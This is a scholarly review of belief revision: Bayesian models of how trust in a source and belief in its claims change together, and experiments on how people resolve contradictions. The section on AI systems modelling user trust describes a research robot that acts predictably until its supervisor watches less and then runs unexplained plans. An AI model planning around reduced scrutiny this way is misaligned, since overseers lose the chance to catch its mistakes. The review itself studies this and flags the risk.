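A person can learn something about a source from how plausible its claims are, even without checking them. Bayesian theories can represent this because they treat beliefs as probabilities and use Bayes' rule to update them when evidence arrives. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional methods of evaluating arguments do not help assess the reliability of the source, while the Bayesian approach captures important aspects of it.

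*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) begins with the example of Anna, who sees a remote acquaintance claim online that vaccines cause autism. Anna believes they do not, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. But if she had considered the acquaintance highly reliable, she should also take the claim somewhat more seriously than before.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this double change. A reliable source asserts a claim H if H is true and denies it if H is false. An unreliable source asserts H with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not H is true. Bovens and Hartmann set *a* at 0.5, as did Merdes and colleagues. The model treats the truth of H and the reliability of the source as independent before the source speaks.

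Suppose Alice's trust in an AI assistant, meaning the probability she gives to its being reliable, is 80%. The assistant offers the explanation that Charlie has a coping strategy, which she had thought only 20% likely. Imagine 100 such cases. In 80 of them the assistant is reliable, and it asserts the explanation in the 16 where the explanation is true. In the other 20 the assistant is unreliable, and it asserts the explanation in 10, where it is right by luck in 2. It therefore asserts the explanation in 26 cases. The explanation is true in 18 of these, so Alice's belief in it rises from 20% to about 69%. The assistant is reliable in only 16 of them, so her trust falls from 80% to about 62%.

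In general, if *h* is her earlier belief in H and *t* is her earlier trust, then after the assertion:

belief in H = h[t + (1 − t)a] / [ht + (1 − t)a]

trust = ht / [ht + (1 − t)a]

The outcome is different when Alice already finds the explanation plausible.

| Belief in H before | Belief in H after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
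| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Alice therefore judges the content and the source together. Her trust rises if she thought the explanation more probable than *a*, and falls if she thought it less probable. A surprising explanation can convince her and still lower her trust in the assistant, which makes the next explanation less convincing. If the assistant gives her a second, unrelated explanation that she also rates at 0.2, her belief in it rises only to about 0.51, and her trust falls again, to about 0.39.

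Her belief and trust depend heavily on how she expects an unreliable assistant to behave. If it would pick at random from twenty possible explanations, it would mention a coping strategy only 5% of the time, so *a* is 0.05. With the other numbers as in the first row, her belief rises to about 0.95 and her trust *rises* to about 0.94, because an unreliable assistant would probably have named something else.

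The model also assumes that a reliable source never errs, so if Alice finds out that one explanation was false, her trust drops to zero and she has no reason to listen to the assistant again. Merdes and colleagues accept that real sources do not answer at random, but they defend the model as a minimal picture that someone can form of a source they know little about.

They compare it with the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, in which a person considers a range of possible reliabilities for a source, from always right through random to always wrong. One mistake then lowers trust without eliminating it. However, someone who thinks a source is usually wrong will treat its assertions as evidence for the opposite. Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a person's earlier opinions can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. They also conclude from simulations that neither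 model solves the basic problem of learning from testimony without an independent check on the source. In the first example, Alice loses trust in the assistant even if its explanation is correct, because she can judge the explanation only by her own belief that it was improbable.

Some evidence suggests that people reason in roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes source and content as influencing each other. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their view of a source.

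### Extra credit for the best explanation

In the Bayesian model, Alice's numbers don't depend on whether H explains anything. They would have been the same if the assistant had asserted any other equally probable claim. For each rival explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies its earlier probability by the probability that explanation gives to the new evidence. The philosopher Igor Douven has defended a rule that adds a bonus to this product for the best available explanation, then rescales all the results so that they sum to 1.

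Suppose Alice is sure that Charlie sleeps well because of either a coping strategy or sleeping pills, and thinks the two equally likely. She learns that he woke up alert this morning, which has a probability of 0.6 if he has a coping strategy and 0.4 if he takes pills. Multiplying each probability by her prior of 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.2, so Bayes' rule raises her belief in the coping strategy to 0.6. If the coping strategy also gets a bonus of 0.1 for being the better explanation, the values become 0.4 and 0.2, and her belief rises to about 0.67.

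Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), objected that a person who gives such bonuses will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Before Alice learns how Charlie woke up, she will sell a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if he has a coping strategy, agreeing to cancel the bet and refund the price if he did not wake up alert. If he did wake up alert, she now values the ticket at 67 cents and will buy it back at that price, losing 7 cents whether or not he has a coping strategy. If he did not wake up alert, she breaks even, but a small side bet on how he woke up can spread the loss so that she loses in either case.

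Douven replied that a person who knows how she will change her mind can foresee the loss and refuse the bets. He also argued that avoiding such losses is only one aim among several. In his simulations of coins with an unknown bias, giving the bonus led on average to high confidence in the true bias sooner than Bayes' rule did, but it also carries a greater risk of becoming confident in something false. *How explanation guides belief change*, a short overview of this research, reports that people sometimes depart from Bayes' rule because they attend to how well something explains the evidence, and that computer models suggest this may be rational.

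It is less clear whether giving this bonus is rational when the explanation comes from an AI assistant. Van Fraassen also pointed out that the best explanation a person has may be the best of a bad lot. An assistant that offers Alice one explanation has largely decided which explanations she considers. If she gives that explanation a bonus because she can think of no rival, she becomes more confident in it because the assistant left the rivals out.

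### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people could not benefit from communication without some defense against mistaken or dishonest speakers, and that the human mind therefore has mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They call this vigilance and contrast it with blind trust. A vigilant listener can still trust a speaker, as long as they would notice signs that they should not.

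Some of these mechanisms concern the source. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and whether the speaker means well, and a speaker can be one without the other. Other mechanisms concern the content, which listeners compare with what they already believe. When the two conflict, a listener who does not trust the speaker can reject the claim, and a listener who trusts the speaker and holds the old belief weakly can correct the belief. But a listener who is confident in both the speaker and the old belief has to become less confident in at least one of them. In the Bayesian model, listeners can lower their confidence in both, as Alice does when her trust falls to 0.62.

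Sperber and colleagues also gave a reason why people offer arguments. A speaker whom the listener does not trust can still persuade by showing that the conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts. An explanation can therefore persuade on its merits only as far as the listener can check it. Alice can judge for herself whether a coping strategy would help a worried person sleep, but she cannot tell by reasoning alone whether Charlie has one, so for that she still depends on the assistant's reliability.

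More recently, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (2024), Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths give a probabilistic model of a listener who considers what the speaker stands to gain by influencing them. In their experiment, participants became more vigilant when the informant stood to benefit from the participants' actions. As a rough illustration, suppose that Alice's assistant belongs to a company that sells a course in coping strategies, and that an unreliable assistant from such a company would credit Charlie's sleep to a coping strategy 90% of the time, whatever the truth. With *a* at 0.9, Alice's belief rises from 0.2 to only about 0.58, compared with 0.69 before, and her trust falls to about 0.47.

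### How AI systems model a user's trust

These theories describe what a listener does or should do. A human-aware AI system must also estimate the listener's trust and plan around it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) models this with a person who supervises a robot over a series of tasks and has one of several levels of trust in it. The less they trust the robot, the more likely they are to watch what it does and to stop it if a plan looks wrong. If they watch, their trust tends to rise when they see what they expected and fall when the plan surprises them.

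The robot can choose an efficient plan that may look strange to the supervisor or a less efficient one that looks sensible. It weighs each plan's immediate efficiency against its effect on trust over the remaining tasks. With a new supervisor, the robot may do better to act predictably for a while. Once the supervisor trusts it enough to watch less, it can use the efficient plans without explaining them. Zahedi and colleagues also tested the model in an experiment with human participants.

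In this model, as in the Bayesian account, something unexpected can lower trust even if it is correct. People also scrutinize a robot less once it has earned enough trust, so designers have to manage the danger that its later mistakes will be harder to catch.

In Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh's *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), which came before their Persona system, the user states separately how much they trust each of the AI's arguments and how certain they are of their own. The system passes these answers through a weighting function from prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people distort probabilities, and then updates its estimate of what the user believes. The paper calls the first quantity trust, but it is closer to acceptance because it concerns a single argument.

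Tracking belief and trust separately helps predict how a user will respond to later explanations. A system that tracked only Alice's belief in the coping strategy would record a rise from 0.2 to 0.69 and classify the explanation as a success. Because it would not record the fall in her trust, it would predict that its second explanation would work as well as the first.

Other models of users have the same gap. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) simulates the human in a persuasive conversation with a language model. The simulated person's beliefs form a network, so coming to believe that short videos reduce attention spans makes them more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into claims, and each claim shifts the relevant beliefs a little.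 The size of the shift depends partly on whether the simulated person responds most to logic, emotion or authority.

A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving this simulation an average of 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing the same role about 65. But the simulation tracks beliefs about the topic under discussion and doesn't estimate the persuader's reliability, so an implausible claim can't lower that estimate.

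## Experiments on how people resolve contradictions by themselves

In 2009, the psychologists Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird published four experiments in which people read a few statements and then a fact that contradicted what the statements implied. Like Alice, the participants had to make sense of a contradiction, but nobody offered them an explanation. One of the rules they read was Alice's, that worried people have insomnia. Walsh and Johnson-Laird concluded that people who meet a contradiction try to explain it, and that as a result they often change their beliefs more than they need to. How well the experiments support this conclusion depends on how one defines minimal change.

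### The diet problem

The standard task combines a general rule, a particular fact and an observation that contradicts what the two imply. For example:

- If you follow this diet, then you lose weight.
- John followed this diet.
- In fact, John did not lose weight. Why?

The instructions tell participants to treat the last statement as certainly true. This example is the one-rule problem. In the spare-rule problem, participants also read that people who follow the diet have a good supply of iron, but nothing about John's supply. In the double-failure problem, they read both rules and learn that John neither lost weight nor had a good supply of iron. Vasileiou and colleagues later used the same three types of problem in experiments that gave participants explanations.

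The spare-rule problem is the most useful for testing minimal change, because different versions of the principle give different answers to it.

| Version of minimal change | Did John follow the diet? | Does he have a good supply of iron? |
|---|---|---|
| Lose the fewest conclusions | No | Yes, if the person had already concluded it |
| Give up no belief unnecessarily | Yes or no | Yes if he followed the diet, otherwise undecided |
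| Change the fewest particular facts | Yes | Yes |

Someone who wants to lose as few conclusions as possible keeps the rule about weight, since it applies to everyone on the diet, and decides that John did not follow the diet. They also keep any conclusion they had already drawn about his iron, because nothing contradicts it. Walsh and Johnson-Laird tested this version by counting changed beliefs. They conceded that some defenders of minimal change might call such counts simplistic, but knew of no other measure that was easy to test in an experiment.

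The second row gives the standard for belief bases, as in kernel revision. A person may give up either the rule about weight or the claim that John followed the diet, but should keep the rule about iron. If they give up the claim about the diet, they are left with no reason to think either that John has enough iron or that he lacks it.

The version in the last row comes from theories that represent a person's beliefs as a picture of the situation instead of a list of sentences. At first, the picture shows John on the diet, thinner and with plenty of iron. The smallest correction changes only his weight. In the corrected picture, he followed the diet and did not lose weight, so the rule is false. Elio and Pelletier (1997) point out in *Belief Change as Propositional Update* that denying the rule is the smaller change under theories of this kind. Under the first version in the table, it is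 the larger change.

Walsh and Johnson-Laird instead predicted that people would usually blame the rule, because it is easy to think of disabling conditions for a diet and hard to think of a good reason why John would not have followed it after all. They expected people to deny the fact more often in the double-failure problem, where they would otherwise have to explain why two rules failed.

### Rules give way more often than facts

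Elio and Pelletier had already found that people tend to give up the rule. In one of their experiments, 120 students chose among given ways to resolve a contradiction. Half read problems made of letters and nonsense syllables, and half read reports from an alien planet where every ancient ruin with a force field has inhabitants called Pylons. When they learned that one such ruin had no Pylons, they could reject the fact that it had a force field, reject the rule, or reject the rule and also become unsure of the fact. Only 14% of those who read the stories rejected the fact, compared with 25% of those who read the symbols.

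The result for symbols is weaker than it looks because two of the three options rejected the rule, so a student choosing at random would have rejected the fact only a third of the time. A later experiment gave 35 students everyday stories and only two options. In one story, a photography club that receives student fees and charges for membership admits people from outside the university, but its by-laws turn out to exclude them. On problems of this kind, 82% of the choices rejected the rule, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

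People may doubt rules more readily than facts without looking for an explanation. Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief revision and uncertain reasoning*, found that people also doubt "either-or" statements more readily than plain facts. They proposed that people doubt rules and "either-or" statements simply because statements that connect two things are more complex.

Walsh and Johnson-Laird considered a related possibility, that people give up rules because they find them less believable than facts. They cited an experiment about a laboratory procedure that was supposed to produce liquid helium. At first, participants found it more believable that the experimenters had followed the procedure than that following it always produced liquid helium. They reversed this judgment after learning that the helium was not liquid. So how believable people find a claim before a contradiction does not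 settle whether they will doubt it afterward. But these participants ended up finding the rule more believable than the fact, which does not fit well with the general pattern of people giving up rules rather than facts.

In their first experiment, Walsh and Johnson-Laird let participants write their explanations freely. Twenty employees of a testing company in Princeton each explained four problems of each type.

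| Problem | Explanations that revised a rule | Explanations that denied the fact |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 72% | 14% |
| Spare rule | 78% | 15% |
| Double failure | 63% | 30% |

The remaining explanations did neither or were too vague to classify. Seventeen of the 20 participants revised rules more often than facts.

These figures count against the version of minimal change in which people give up as few conclusions as possible, because it predicts that most people will deny the fact. It also predicts that people will deny the fact less often in the spare-rule problem, where doing so would put a further conclusion at risk, than in the one-rule problem. They did not deny it less often, but with 20 people and so few denials, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Both theories predicted the rise to 30% in the double-failure problem, so it does not help decide between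 them.

The figures are consistent with the other two versions, because giving up the rule and keeping the fact is an allowed repair under one and the recommended repair under the other.

Only 5% of all the explanations flatly denied the rule. Another 35% described a disabling condition, and 27% said that the first part of the rule was not always enough to bring about the second. The scoring counted all three as revisions of the rule, so it is misleading to say that the participants gave it up. Someone who says that John lost no weight because he never exercised can still believe that the diet works for people who exercise. They have added an exception and may have kept all their other predictions, which arguably makes this a smaller change than denying that John was on the diet.

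Elio and Pelletier call this "patching" a rule. They consider it better than becoming less confident in the rule, because a person with a patched rule knows when to rely on it. Elio (1998) later found in *How to Disbelieve p -> q* that how people modify a rule they "disbelieve" depends on the kind of knowledge it expresses. People do not give up promises, definitions and causal rules equally readily, though all have the form "if this, then that".

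### What happens to the conclusion about iron

In their second experiment, Walsh and Johnson-Laird gave spare-rule problems to 31 students at Princeton. On half of the problems, the students first explained why John had not lost weight. They then answered the question "Did John have a good supply of iron?" Their answers depended heavily on the explanation they had just given.

| Explanation | Iron: yes | Iron: maybe | Iron: no |
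|---|---|---|---|
| Revised the rule about weight | 27% | 27% | 4% |
| Denied that John followed the diet | 4% | 10% | 26% |

Walsh and Johnson-Laird report that 84% of these responses broke minimal change. That figure includes every response in which the student revised the rule about weight, whatever the student then said about iron. It includes the 27% who revised the rule but still thought that John had enough iron, which is the answer that follows from the other two versions in the first table. Walsh and Johnson-Laird also note that random answers would have broken their standard two-thirds of the time.

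A better test is what people said about iron after denying that John followed the diet. In 65% of these responses, they said that he did *not* have a good supply. No version in the table leads to this answer. Denying the diet removes the reason to think that John has enough iron, but he could be getting it from other food. However, the problem did not rule out reading the diet as John's only likely source of iron, and a student who read it that way would have been right to say no.

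Becoming unsure about the iron is easier to defend than denying it. Elio and Pelletier tested this with chains of two rules. For example, someone might believe that Carol stays at the Hilton whenever she is in Chicago, that she meets clients whenever she stays at the Hilton, and that she is in Chicago now. They then learn that she is not at the Hilton. In 81% of choices, people marked the last conclusion in such a chain (here, that Carol meets clients) as uncertain, and in the other 19% they kept it. The options did not include denying it. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may pay more attention to which beliefs depend on which than to how many beliefs they change. Kernel revision would predict this, since a conclusion that depends on an abandoned belief is abandoned too.

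Some philosophers think that people should keep a conclusion even after losing their reason for it, as long as nothing contradicts it. A defender of this view could object that the Princeton students may have had no belief about John's iron to keep, because they may never have thought about it until somebody asked. In the third experiment, therefore, 40 students at the University of Plymouth wrote down what followed from the statements before learning that one of the rules had failed. Walsh and Johnson-Laird excluded three who had not followed the instructions. The others rejected the second conclusion on 51% of the problems and accepted it on only 15%. None of the responses that denied the fact kept the conclusion. When the new information confirmed a rule instead, students rejected the other conclusion only 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that people do not keep conclusions after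 losing their reasons for them.

The same two experiments make the preference for blaming rules look less reliable. Participants denied the fact in 15% of their explanations for spare-rule problems in the first experiment, but in 40% and 46% in the second and third. The participants and the instructions differed, and the results don't show which difference mattered. An AI system that always expected its user to revise the rule would have been wrong nearly half the time with the students in Plymouth.

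Explaining the contradiction also made students less likely to reject the conclusion about iron. In the first half of the second experiment, those who had explained it rejected the conclusion 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had not. The explainers more often answered "maybe". Walsh and Johnson-Laird suggest that thinking of an explanation had alerted the students to other possibilities.

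The fourth experiment tested whether people's revisions depend on how easily they can explain the contradiction. Twenty-five students read pairs of rules, one with many disabling conditions (circumstances in which the rule fails) and one with few. For example, the rule "if a television is on, there is a picture on the screen" fails if the antenna is broken or the station is off the air. Exceptions to the rule "if a television is on, it consumes energy" are much harder to find. One group learned that a television that was supposedly on had no picture, and 57% of their answers accepted that it consumed energy. The other group learned that the television consumed no energy, and only 21% of their answers accepted that there was a picture.

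Walsh and Johnson-Laird argue that students who heard about the missing picture could blame the rule and keep everything else, while the others had to conclude that the television was off. That is plausible, but the groups also answered different questions. One question was about energy, which a working television always uses, and the other was about the picture, which can fail for many reasons. A television that uses no energy also can't show a picture. Ordinary knowledge about televisions would therefore produce much the same difference between the groups, even if nobody tried to explain the contradiction.

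Elio and Pelletier tested the picture-based versions of minimal change more directly. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure which new picture is closest to the old one, and these sometimes give different answers. Suppose you believe that four lamps are either all on or all off, and then learn that the first is on and the last two are off. Under one proposal, you should conclude that the second lamp is off, because then only one lamp differs from the "all off" picture. Another proposal leaves the second lamp undecided.

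Elio and Pelletier gave 120 students five abstract problems on which four such proposals yielded different patterns of answers. Almost nobody followed any one proposal throughout. In a follow-up, 43 students tended to keep only what was certain and mark everything else as uncertain, even when this lost information. For instance, they preferred "both are uncertain" to "exactly one of them is true". So although blaming the rule fits a picture-based theory, people do not seem to reach that answer by looking for the closest picture.

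### Explanations that add something new

The experiments on John's diet mostly concern which beliefs people give up, but people can also violate minimal change by adding beliefs. In the viper problem, people more often supposed that the victim had received an antidote than simply denied a premise. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report that people still preferred such explanations when they saw all the options side by side. Theories of belief bases cannot produce the antidote explanation, because the revised list contains only old beliefs and the new fact. The result thus counts against the version of minimal change that is consistent with the first experiment on John's diet.

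Probability may not be why people choose the antidote explanation. In *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies* (Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird, 2005), participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. In the viper case, this would mean rating "the victim received an antidote, which neutralized the venom" as more probable than "the victim received an antidote". But the longer statement cannot be more probable, because whenever it is true the shorter one is true too. People seem to rate an explanation more highly for being complete, even when this conflicts with the laws of probability.

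If people first explain a contradiction and then revise their beliefs based on that explanation, those who already have an explanation should revise faster. *Cognitive changes from explanations* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) reports two experiments in which participants with an explanation in mind were quicker to modify inconsistent statements to make them consistent. This result supports the proposed order but doesn't show how much people revise, since a person could quickly make a very small change.

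*Latest results* (Byrne, 2012) summarizes five studies by the same two psychologists in which people became worse at detecting a contradiction after they had explained it. People who had only judged which of the events described was more surprising did not show the effect, so thinking about the statements was not enough to cause it.

According to the summary, the explainers had come to read the rules as holding by default, meaning usually rather than always. A single exception doesn't contradict such a rule, as with Alice's rule about worry, so the result fits the versions of minimal change that protect if-then beliefs. This reading is a mistake only if the speaker meant the rule to have no exceptions. Someone checking a safety regulation or a mathematical claim would need to notice whether it allows exceptions.

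### Causal chains

In the diet problem, participants had to infer the belief about John's iron themselves. In their 2015 experiments, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested whether people also abandon things they have been told directly. Participants read stories made up of three short statements. In one story, David put a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsed and the vase broke. Participants then learned that David did not in fact put a book on the shelf, and answered questions such as "Did the shelf collapse?" In other stories, the events were unrelated. For example, Robert heard a creak in the closet, the faucet dripped and the lawn sprinklers started.

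In the first of these experiments, with 32 people, a fact contradicted the first event in a story. Participants still believed in the other two events only 25% of the time when the story formed a causal chain, compared with 89% when the events were unrelated. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird call this spread of disbelief a domino effect. It mostly affected later events. When the new fact contradicted the middle event of a causal story, 84% of answers still accepted the first event, but only 26% accepted the last.

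A second experiment, with 20 people, left out questions about the contradicted event, in case those questions had made participants distrust the whole story. The figure for causal chains was 18%. In a third, 24 people rated the likelihood of each event from −3 to +3. After learning that the first event of a causal chain had not happened, they gave the next event an average rating of −1.77, compared with +1.58 when the events were unrelated.

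The domino effect is the clearest evidence against the principle that people give up no belief unnecessarily. "The shelf collapsed" is a separate statement that does not contradict the news that David left the shelf alone, so it belongs to no kernel and kernel revision would keep it. But this conclusion assumes that participants stored the three statements separately. If they remembered a single story, in which David's book brought down the shelf and broke the vase, the new fact contradicted that one belief and they had to give it up. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird themselves think that readers join the events together as they read.

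People could show this effect even if they revise their beliefs well. Shelves rarely collapse with nothing new on them, so a person who learns that there was no book has good reason to doubt the collapse. Suppose that a narrator who has made one mistake is still nine times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it did not. A listener who first thought it 50% likely that the faucet dripped should become 90% confident after the report. But if the listener thinks that a shelf without a new book on it had only a 4% chance of collapsing, the same report should raise this to only about 27%. These numbers are invented, and the experiment measured how often people said yes, not how confident they were. But the example shows that people who follow Bayes' rule could produce a large domino effect without any special desire for an explanation.

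The Bayesian account also predicts some doubt about a cause when its effect did not happen. If the vase did not break, the shelf is a little less likely to have fallen. The likelihood ratings fit this prediction. When the new fact contradicted the last event of a causal chain, participants rated the two earlier events 0.42 and −0.04 on average, compared with 1.75 and 1.38 for unrelated events. However, some of the causal events may have seemed less likely from the start. The causal stories contained gunshots, bursting light bulbs and a car crash, while the others contained barking dogs and a mail delivery. Participants gave no ratings before the contradiction, so the ratings cannot rule this out.

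Loss of trust in the narrator cannot explain the domino effect by itself. The narrator of the unrelated events had also made a mistake, yet people still believed the rest of what they had read. The effect depends on what people know about causes, whether they use that knowledge to build an explanation or to estimate probabilities. On either account, the number of changed beliefs is a poor predictor of what people will do.

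### One anomaly or several

These experiments all used beliefs that participants had just acquired, whereas *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies* (Williams, Walker and Lombrozo) studied beliefs that people already held. 275 adults were asked to work out how a university ranks students who take different courses. Most people first think that the student with the higher mark should come first, or the one who is further above the class average. The university actually ranked students by how far they were above their class average relative to the spread of marks in that class.

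Suppose Sarah gets 85% in a class where the average is 79% and marks are typically 8 points away from it. Tom gets 69% in a class where the average is 65% and marks are typically 3 points away. Sarah has the higher mark and is further above her class average, by 6 points to Tom's 4. But her lead is only 0.75 times the typical distance in her class, while Tom's is 1.33 times the typical distance in his, so the university would rank Tom higher. That result is an anomaly for someone with the usual ideas about ranking.

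Participants studied five ranked pairs for 90 seconds each. For some participants, one of the five pairs was an anomaly, and for others, four were. Half of the participants had to explain each ranking, while the rest wrote down whatever thoughts they had. All of them ranked new pairs before and after studying, which showed whether they had adopted the university's method.

With four anomalies, the people who explained the rankings improved more than those who just wrote down their thoughts. With one anomaly, the explainers improved slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues conjecture that a person with a single anomaly to explain may explain it away, for instance as a clerical error, and so keep the old belief. Among the people who just wrote down their thoughts, those who saw four anomalies improved no more than those who saw one.

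These results show that findings from the diet and viper problems don't apply to explanation in general. When people have their own ideas about what is fair or sensible, explaining a surprise doesn't necessarily make them revise their beliefs more. Williams and colleagues expect that explaining is more likely to protect old beliefs when people hold them strongly, and they cite their own earlier experiments in which explaining made learning worse. They add that keeping an old belief is sometimes right, because a single odd observation may well be an error.

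## Experiments in which people revise their beliefs after being given an explanation

In the diet and viper problems, people had to explain the contradiction themselves, whereas someone who asks an AI assistant about a surprising fact is given an explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues studied both situations in three experiments with about 60 people each. They concluded that people prefer revisions guided by an explanation, and that these revisions usually change more than is needed to restore consistency. The first conclusion has fairly good support, but the second depends heavily on how they counted changes.

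### Explaining a contradiction, and revising after an explanation

In the first experiment, 62 people recruited online worked through nine everyday problems, three each of the one-rule, spare-rule and double-failure types. Some, such as John's diet, came from the older research. Others concerned sugary drinks, loud music and a match that would not light. Participants read that two or three "speakers" had stated the rules and the particular fact, and that they themselves knew the contradicting statement to be true. They then explained in their own words what was going on.

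The researchers sorted the explanations by the revision each one implied. They called the revision non-minimal if the explanation rejected a rule or named a disabling condition for it, and minimal if it rejected the particular fact. They could classify 499 explanations, about 89% of the total, and 416 of those (83.4%) implied a non-minimal revision.

This agrees with the older finding that people give up rules more often than facts. However, Walsh and Johnson-Laird's participants denied the fact about twice as often when two rules failed as when one did, while in this study the two rates were almost equal, at 18.6% and 18.0%. The choice of problems may be the reason, since a single disabling condition often explained both failures. For example, a wet match produces neither light nor smoke.

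In the second experiment, another 60 people saw the same nine problems, each with an explanation that the researchers had chosen from the most plausible disabling conditions in the first experiment. In one problem, participants read that people with a fever have a high temperature, that Maria had a fever, and that she did not have a high temperature. The explanation was that people who have taken fever-reducing drugs may not have a high temperature. Participants wrote which statements they would keep, discard or alter, and how they would alter them. The researchers classified 483 responses and counted 413 (85.5%) as non-minimal, meaning that the person had changed a rule or more than two statements.

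| Problem | Non-minimal when people explained it themselves | Non-minimal when people received an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 82.0% | 79.4% |
| Spare rule | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| Double failure | 81.4% | 85.9% |
| All | 83.4% | 85.5% |

Vasileiou and colleagues describe the preference as even stronger when people receive an explanation, but the overall difference is two percentage points, and on one-rule problems the preference was weaker with an explanation. The researchers also inferred the revisions in the first experiment, while participants stated them in the second. Neither experiment had a group that filled in the same keep-discard-alter form without an explanation, which would be needed to learn what the explanation contributed.

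The 2024 paper by Vasileiou and Yeoh reports the same first experiment, but its second experiment used only the spare-rule and double-failure problems. In that experiment, 289 of 313 responses (92.3%) counted as non-minimal. The 2025 rate was 88.7% on those two types and 85.5% overall, so about half of the drop from 92.3% comes from adding the one-rule problems.

On the spare-rule problems in the 2024 paper, where one change is enough, people changed an average of 1.71 statements according to the paper's table and 1.65 according to its text. Either way, some people changed more than the one rule that had failed. This is better evidence of unnecessary change than the 92.3% figure, because it doesn't depend on treating every change to a rule as large.

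### What the explanations left open

The researchers vouched for the source of each explanation, and the published materials do not present that source as an AI. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would accept an explanation from an AI. The participants also may not have held the beliefs they revised, since these were claims by unnamed speakers.

All nine explanations described disabling conditions, so they gave people a reason to doubt the rule but not the particular fact. If the explanation in Maria's case had been that a nurse mixed up two charts and Maria never had a fever, most people would presumably have given up the fact and kept the rule. The 85.5% may therefore reflect the kind of explanation the researchers supplied more than any general preference for revising rules.

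Seen this way, the 70 of 483 responses (14.5%) that changed the particular fact are the more surprising result, because Vasileiou and Yeoh's explanation-guided operator does not allow a person to give up a fact that the explanation relies on. On the one-rule problems, about one in five responses changed it. The coding treats an altered fact like a discarded one, so some of these people may only have added a detail, such as "Maria had a fever but had taken something for it". Even so, an AI system would sometimes have been wrong if it had predicted that every user would keep the fact.

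The explanations are also weaker than they seem. Seven of the nine describe only something that "may" fail to happen. None of the nine includes the fact that the disabling condition was present, so participants had to guess that Maria had taken a drug. None therefore meets the formal theory's requirement that an explanation imply the fact it explains. Bob told Alice that Charlie *had* a coping strategy, whereas the participants got something closer to a second general rule, which listed an exception to the first.

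The coding counts adding an exception to a rule as non-minimal, just like discarding the rule. It also conflicts with the formal theory, because in Vasileiou and Yeoh's worked example the revision labeled "minimal" gives up the rule for Charlie. Participants in the first two experiments had no separate rule for Maria, so anyone who wanted to exempt only her had to alter the general rule, which the researchers counted as a large change.

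Vasileiou and Yeoh also say their results refute the idea that people preserve if-then beliefs when they revise. The results don't support this claim, because the percentages don't separate people who amended a rule from those who discarded it.

The researchers also had no category for people who changed nothing, and left those responses out as inconsistent. But a participant who thinks the rule only usually holds can change nothing and still be consistent, and the word "may" in most of the explanations encourages that reading. Even if every unclassified response in the second experiment had been minimal, the non-minimal share would still have been about 76%. The doubt is therefore about what the researchers' label means, not about whether most responses fell under it.

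### Lists of specific cases

The third experiment is a stronger test because it let people suspend a rule for one case. Another 60 participants saw each general rule written out as several specific ones. In the first problem, the list was:

- If orange juice contains sugar, it gives Tom energy.
- If orange juice contains sugar, it gives Sarah energy.
- If cola contains sugar, it gives Tom energy.
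- If cola contains sugar, it gives Sarah energy.
- This orange juice contains sugar.
- This cola contains sugar.

Participants then learned that the orange juice did not give Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. Changing only the first statement restores consistency, so a person who also changes the statements about Sarah has changed more than necessary. Sarah corresponds to Diana in Alice's story.

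The researchers called a revision non-minimal if it changed more than one statement in the one-rule and spare-rule problems, or more than two in the double-failure problems. By this standard, 317 of 472 classified responses (67.2%) were non-minimal.

| Problem | Statements in the list | Changes allowed as minimal | Average changes | Non-minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 6 | 1 | 2.14 | 72.0% |
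| Spare rule | 10 | 1 | 2.87 | 65.4% |
| Double failure | 10 | 2 | 3.81 | 64.2% |

Vasileiou and colleagues infer from the averages that people make more unnecessary changes as problems become more complex. But the longer lists also gave people more statements to change. As a share of the list, the averages do not rise steadily (36%, 29% and 38%). The averages also exceed the allowed number of changes by about the same amount in the spare-rule problems (1.87) and the double-failure problems (1.81).

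A more serious difficulty is that many of the extra changes may follow from the explanation. Someone who concludes that Tom has a metabolic disorder should expect that cola won't give him energy either, and will change both statements about Tom. The coding counts the second change as unnecessary. But if the person takes the explanation to mean that sugary drinks do not give Tom energy, it contradicts the statement about Tom and cola, so a second change is necessary.

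The other problems have the same structure. If the Browns did not complain about the rock music because they were away on vacation, they will not complain about the electronic music either. If Jane can't light a match because it is wet, Peter can't light it either.

By a rough count, participants who changed every rule that the explanation plausibly covers, and nothing else, would make 1.3 to 2 changes on average in the one-rule problems, 2 to 3.3 in the spare-rule problems, and 3.3 to 4 in the double-failure problems. The reported averages fall inside the last two ranges and slightly above the first. People who reasoned carefully about Tom and never changed the statements about Sarah could therefore have produced most of the result.

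Minimal change and explanation-guided revision both allow this, so only changes to the statements about Sarah could distinguish between the two theories. The published results include how many changes people made in each problem and whether they discarded or altered statements, but not which statements they changed.

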